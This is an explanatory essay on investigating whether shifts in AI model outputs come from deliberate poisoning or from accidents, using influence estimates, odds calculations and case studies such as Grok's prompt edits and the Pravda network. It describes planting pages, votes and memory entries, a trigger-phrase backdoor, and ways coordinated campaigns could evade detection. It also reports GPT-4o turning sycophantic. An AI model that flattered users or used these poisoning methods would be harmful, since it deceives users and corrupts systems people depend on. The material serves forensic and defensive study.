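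All 611 reviews that favour A also get exactly the same score, because the formula measures each example's effect on the model, and honest and paid reviews have the same effect.

The estimates are rough for large language models. For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so developers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop before that.

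Suppose the training data contain 111 planted pages and a million pages that have no effect on the choice between A and B, and that the typical random error in a page's estimated influence is as large as the true influence of one planted page. If the developer inspects every page that scores more than three times the typical error, they will find about 1,350 harmless pages and two or three planted ones. If the individual errors are independent, the estimate for the 111 pages as a group has an error of only about 10%. As with reviews, though, the developer first has to know which pages form the group.

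Scores for single training examples also gave uneven results in the tests by Weckbecker and colleagues on subliminal learning, where no example looks guilty.

Shan and colleagues published an older method, Poison Forensics, in 2022. According to Zhang and colleagues' work on RAGForensics, it starts with an input that a neural network misclassified, then repeatedly sorts the training data into clusters and discards those that seem harmless, until only the poisoned data remain.

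The RAGForensics team adapted the idea to retrieved documents as a comparison for their own system. A language model split the retrieved texts into two clusters, and the researchers checked which cluster produced the wrong answer. The adapted version missed at most 2% of planted texts that contained explicit instructions to the model, but 30% to 63% of those that read like ordinary passages. The result is weak evidence about the original method, which worked on training data, but it suggests that clustering has trouble when the planted material resembles the rest of the data.

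### What access to weights and data adds

The shop can swap its prompt, documents and memory, and use any version of the model that the provider still offers, all without seeing the model's weights. An outside auditor who can only ask questions can't swap any of these components. TracLLM normally uses the probability that the model assigns to an answer. If the provider hides these probabilities, the operator can instead measure how closely the text of each new answer resembles the original. Wang and colleagues report that this version also works well.

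Having the model's weights helps surprisingly little with tracing an answer to the documents behind it. With the weights, an operator can calculate gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to each word the model read. In the test with 50 retrieved texts, this took 1.7 seconds per answer but found 11% of the planted texts.

Weights matter more when the preference is in the model itself, but the investigator also needs the training data. The weights let them confirm that the new model favours A even when it reads the same documents as the old one, but they can't identify the pages responsible without the data. If they have only the data, they can count the pages that praise A and see who published them, but can't show that those pages changed the model.

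A developer who has both can estimate the influence of a suspicious group. If the group is part of a small fine-tuning dataset, the developer can also check the estimate directly, because repeating that stage takes comparatively little compute. If copies of the model were saved during training and A's share jumps between two of them, the data used for training between them is worth examining, though pages scattered evenly through the training data would produce no such jump.

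A shop that rents its model from a provider doesn't have the model's weights or training data. It can show the provider that the new version raised A's share by five points with everything else held fixed, but only the provider can look for the cause.

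## Telling attack from accident and finding who is responsible

Suppose the provider finds a few dozen pages praising A in the new model's training data. It still has to decide whether somebody put them there to change the model's answers. Honest and paid praise can look the same, so the provider has to consider how common attacks are and how much better an attack explains the evidence than an accident does.

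### Most changes flagged as attacks will be innocent

Nobody knows what share of changes are hostile, and it surely differs between systems, but this example assumes one in 1,000. The operator's test catches 90% of hostile changes and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 changes, 100 are hostile, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent ones, so only about 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged changes are hostile.

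The same calculation is easier to extend in odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if the change is hostile than if it is innocent. For this test the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying the starting odds by 18 gives the new odds:

(1/999) × 18 ≈ 1/55.

A second, independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability to 24%. A third raises it to 85%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. For example, a discount code handed out in one student residence could produce a group of accounts that opened in the same week and share a network address, so those two clues are not independent.

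The result also depends on the share of unexplained shifts assumed to be attacks. If that share is one in 1,000, the expected number of attacks among the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found in deployed models is 0.04. A higher share may be reasonable for shifts in product recommendations, since Microsoft caught 31 companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. If one unexplained shift in 20 is an attack, a single positive test raises the probability of an attack to 49%.

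Who benefits from a shift is weak evidence of who caused it, even when it looks incriminating. If a system's output shifts from product B towards product A, A's seller profits, but any shift between two products benefits one of the sellers. If accidental shifts favor each product equally often, the direction can at most double the odds that A's seller is behind it.

### Accidents that resemble slow attacks

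A slow attack produces a large shift through small changes that each pass inspection. Companies also produce such shifts by accident, so the pattern alone doesn't establish an attack.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal in training. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

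Before launch, the update generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

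The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and part of the update had trained the model to give answers users like.

Hillel and colleagues attacked the same kind of feedback in their vote-planting experiment. If a group had been voting for flattery on purpose, GPT-4o's answers could have shifted in the same way and passed the same checks. But OpenAI notes that ordinary users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the shift can be explained without an attacker. Anyone who suspected an attack would need further evidence, such as an unusual number of votes from a few accounts.

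Several accidents can also overlap. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then began to increase the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token. An older workaround had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

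Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and users' first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints spiked on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change.

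Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further, and they would also slow a search for an attacker. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

A similar case followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes:

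- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour.
- On 16 April, it added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found its effect by removing lines from the prompt and running a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

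In the slowest of these accidents, several generations of OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not seem alarming at the time. After another rise with GPT-5.4, the investigators found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The rate per response was therefore almost 80 times as high with that personality as without it.

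The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit of mentioning them then spread to answers without the personality. The investigators found many such words in text used to train GPT-5.5, which had the habit too because its training started before they found the cause.

If an insider had designed a reward to promote a brand, the same kind of investigation could have found that reward. The investigators would still have needed design documents or messages to learn whether the designer intended the promotion.

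These cases show that approved changes often combine into something nobody approved, so that pattern is weak evidence of an attack. We can't use them to estimate how rare attacks are, though, because companies write postmortems about problems that users noticed and engineers managed to explain, which leaves out any attack that went unnoticed. The accounts also come from the companies themselves, and outsiders don't have the records to check them.

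### What outsiders could verify about Grok

People at xAI deliberately changed Grok's system prompt several times in 2025, and the main uncertainty is who approved them. In February, the prompt included an instruction to suppress criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

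The May edit, which made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, was much easier to notice. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented it the same day. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got an answer about South African farmers. She concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and Grok kept making nearly identical points. Her reasoning works for a crude edit, but a subtle one could leave the answers as varied as before.

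Nearly two days after the edit, xAI said that an employee had made it and that some people had "circumvented" its code review. Cheddar pointed out that xAI did not name anyone. The company promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

Outsiders can read a published prompt to see the instructions the company says it uses, but they can't tell from it who wrote an earlier version or whether a manager asked for that version. The prompt is also only one way to change a chatbot's answers. After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's replies on the same subjects stayed softer than before. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or another hidden control, though a change in the documents Grok retrieved could have had a similar effect.

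In July, the published record turned out to be incomplete. Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed Grok shifting to the right, which an expert linked to a new instruction to treat media sources as biased. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, read the published prompts and guessed that the line about biased media and another allowing "politically incorrect" claims were responsible.

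Two days later, Willison quoted xAI's explanation. After removing and testing parts of the instructions, the company blamed three different lines, including one that told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Willison found that this line did not appear in the published history, so an outsider who tested every published line would still have missed it.

In the most informative outside test, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, with the system prompts xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, a version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. FlowingData (2025) quotes the Times as finding that by 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, mostly on social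 issues.

This is a component swap, so it is good evidence that the prompts caused the differences between the tested versions, but it can't measure the effect of instructions missing from the published record. The leftward shifts also show that a deliberate change can have effects its author probably didn't want. An investigator who establishes that a change was deliberate therefore can't assume that all of its effects were intended.

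Musk's public statements are also evidence of the company's aims. In June, he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and the instructions changed within weeks. The rightward shift was therefore probably company policy, not an attack as the word is used here, even if users felt misled. The May edit was made the same way and also pushed a political view. If xAI's account is right, the difference is that nobody had authorised it, but only xAI has the records to prove that.

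### The dispute over the Pravda network

Nobody doubts that the company's own staff changed Grok's instructions. The Pravda network is harder to judge because its operators have no access to the chatbots they may be trying to influence. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a practice it called *LLM grooming*.

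A month later Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran tests from Manchester and Bern on four chatbots and found much less repetition. The table adds details of the NewsGuard audit reported by The Decoder and details of the later study reported by UTS (2025), an Australian university.

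| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) |
| Questions | Based on 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives |
| Answers repeating disinformation | 33% | 5% |
| Other findings | 48% identified the story as disinformation, and 18% were inconclusive | 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites |

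Much of the gap may come from how the prompts were written. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion piece, says that two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either tried to provoke the falsehood or presented it as fact. It also says that NewsGuard counted replies urging caution about unverified claims as disinformation and refused to share its prompts with journalists.

If the remaining third of the prompts were neutral and produced a 5% rate, a 47% rate on the loaded ones would give NewsGuard's overall figure. Both studies' results could then be correct for the questions used, but neither would show how often people encounter these claims in everyday use.

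Low rates in tests of the same stories later in the year don't show that the March figure was wrong. NewsGuard's report had attracted wide attention by then, so providers may have corrected these particular answers, and fact-checkers had had more time to publish. In one informal later check, described in a UTS article, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's stories and linked to fact-checkers. Alyukov and colleagues, in their appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, list no references to Pravda sites for one of these stories, the claim that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social.

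The studies also explain the answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues attribute references to Kremlin-linked sites to *data voids*, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. On this view, a chatbot cites a Pravda page because it finds little else. Lawfare likewise distinguishes failures caused by propaganda spreading across the web from deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots.

The two explanations can both be true, because a data void can explain why a chatbot used a page, and a wish to influence chatbots can explain why somebody published it. Germain's hot-dog page filled a data void, and he wrote it to fool chatbots. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to look for data voids.

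A better-designed test could measure how much each explanation contributes. Researchers could first compare topics with similar numbers of articles from the Pravda network but different amounts of reliable coverage. If data voids explain the answers, references to Pravda should be common only where reliable coverage is scarce. They could then compare topics with similar amounts of reliable coverage but different numbers of Pravda articles. If flooding the web works, references should rise with the number of articles, even on well-covered topics. The researchers would have to ask neutral questions and publish them.

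Providers could do more because they control the search step. They could block the network's sites and replay the same questions. If a chatbot still repeated the claim from another page, the network's sites weren't necessary for that answer. Replaying the questions with search switched off would show whether the claim was already in the model's weights.

These tests are harder to apply when other sites repeat the material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, so blocking the sites would not necessarily remove their influence.

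None of these experiments would reveal the operators' purpose. One sign that they care about chatbots is the small human audience. The Decoder reports that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios describes a talk in Moscow that NewsGuard says foreshadowed the strategy. The talk suggests that people were discussing the idea, but it would be much stronger evidence of the operators' purpose if the speaker directed the network.

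The operators could also have other aims, such as influencing search engines. DFRLab notes that citing Pravda sites can get around restrictions on sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined "LLM grooming" claim only a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

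### How much evidence an accusation needs

The strongest evidence of intent usually comes from outside the AI system. An example would be a contract, signed before the shift, to pay a writer for fifty reviews "so that the assistant recommends A". Such a contract would be hard to explain innocently. Evidence that the seller asked the assistant the same question after each batch of reviews would also help, though honest companies also check what chatbots tell customers.

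Concealment is good evidence of intent when an honest person would have had little reason to hide the action. A company that hides an instruction to an assistant behind a summary button clearly wants to influence the assistant, but a reviewer who uses a false name may only want privacy.

Evidence that someone acted deliberately may still point to the wrong person. A log can tie a prompt edit to employee 17's account, but someone else may have used a stolen password. The seller of B could also buy clumsy fake reviews praising A to try to get A banned from the shop. Obvious fakes that benefit A are therefore weaker evidence against A's seller than they seem, particularly if that seller would have known the shop could spot them.

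The certainty an operator needs depends on the action it plans to take. Suppose wrongly banning an honest seller does nine times as much harm as failing to ban a dishonest one. Banning is then justified only if the probability of guilt is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Holding back new reviews for a week harms an honest seller much less. If that harm is a quarter of the harm from letting a campaign continue, the threshold is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20%.

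Two positive tests raised the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 24%. That is enough to hold the reviews but far too little for a ban, especially since the 24% includes the chance that someone other than A's seller is responsible. A public accusation probably needs stronger evidence than a ban, because it is harder to undo.

### Campaigns with no single author

All of this assumes that there is one culprit, but a movement that emerged in 2026 urges people to poison the data on which AI companies train their models. When people answer such a call, their purpose may be obvious, but their individual effects may be almost impossible to measure. In contrast, the operator may be able to measure the effect of the campaign by the seller of A, but not prove its purpose.

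Suppose 1,000 strangers each publish one page and together move A's share by five points. If the effects are additive, each page contributes 0.005 points, which is even harder to measure than the effect of one of the seller's reviews. Each contributor could truthfully say that the model would have behaved almost the same without their page.

The effects add up like this only if everyone pushes in the same direction. If 1,000 people each push the model equally hard in independent random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 32 (√1,000) times one person's effect. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor all taught the model the same trigger phrase. If 250 strangers had each invented their own phrase, they would have been unlikely to plant a backdoor.

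An effective movement therefore needs shared instructions, a common text or a tool that produces the material. Sharing these widely enough to recruit strangers makes them easier for developers to find. A developer who has the text can search the training data for copies and close variants, which is far easier than looking for unrelated pages. Participants can rewrite the text to evade this search, but the more they change it, the less certain it is that their pages will still reinforce one another.

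Whoever wrote the instructions is the closest thing to a single author, but may not have published any of the poisoned pages. The contributors published them, though some may not have understood what the pages would do. Responsibility is similarly shared for some of the memory tampering that Microsoft found, because a plug-in's maker supplied the method and each company chose to promote itself with it.

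Sometimes people act without shared instructions, as when fifty sellers each rank their own product first. The Pravda sites mix coordination with independent work, since they republish articles by many authors who may have been writing for human readers.

The operator can limit the damage without settling who is to blame. It can stop counting a company's ranking of its own products as independent evidence and treat fifty copies of an article as one source. These rules apply equally to honest and dishonest publishers, so the operator doesn't have to prove intent before using them.
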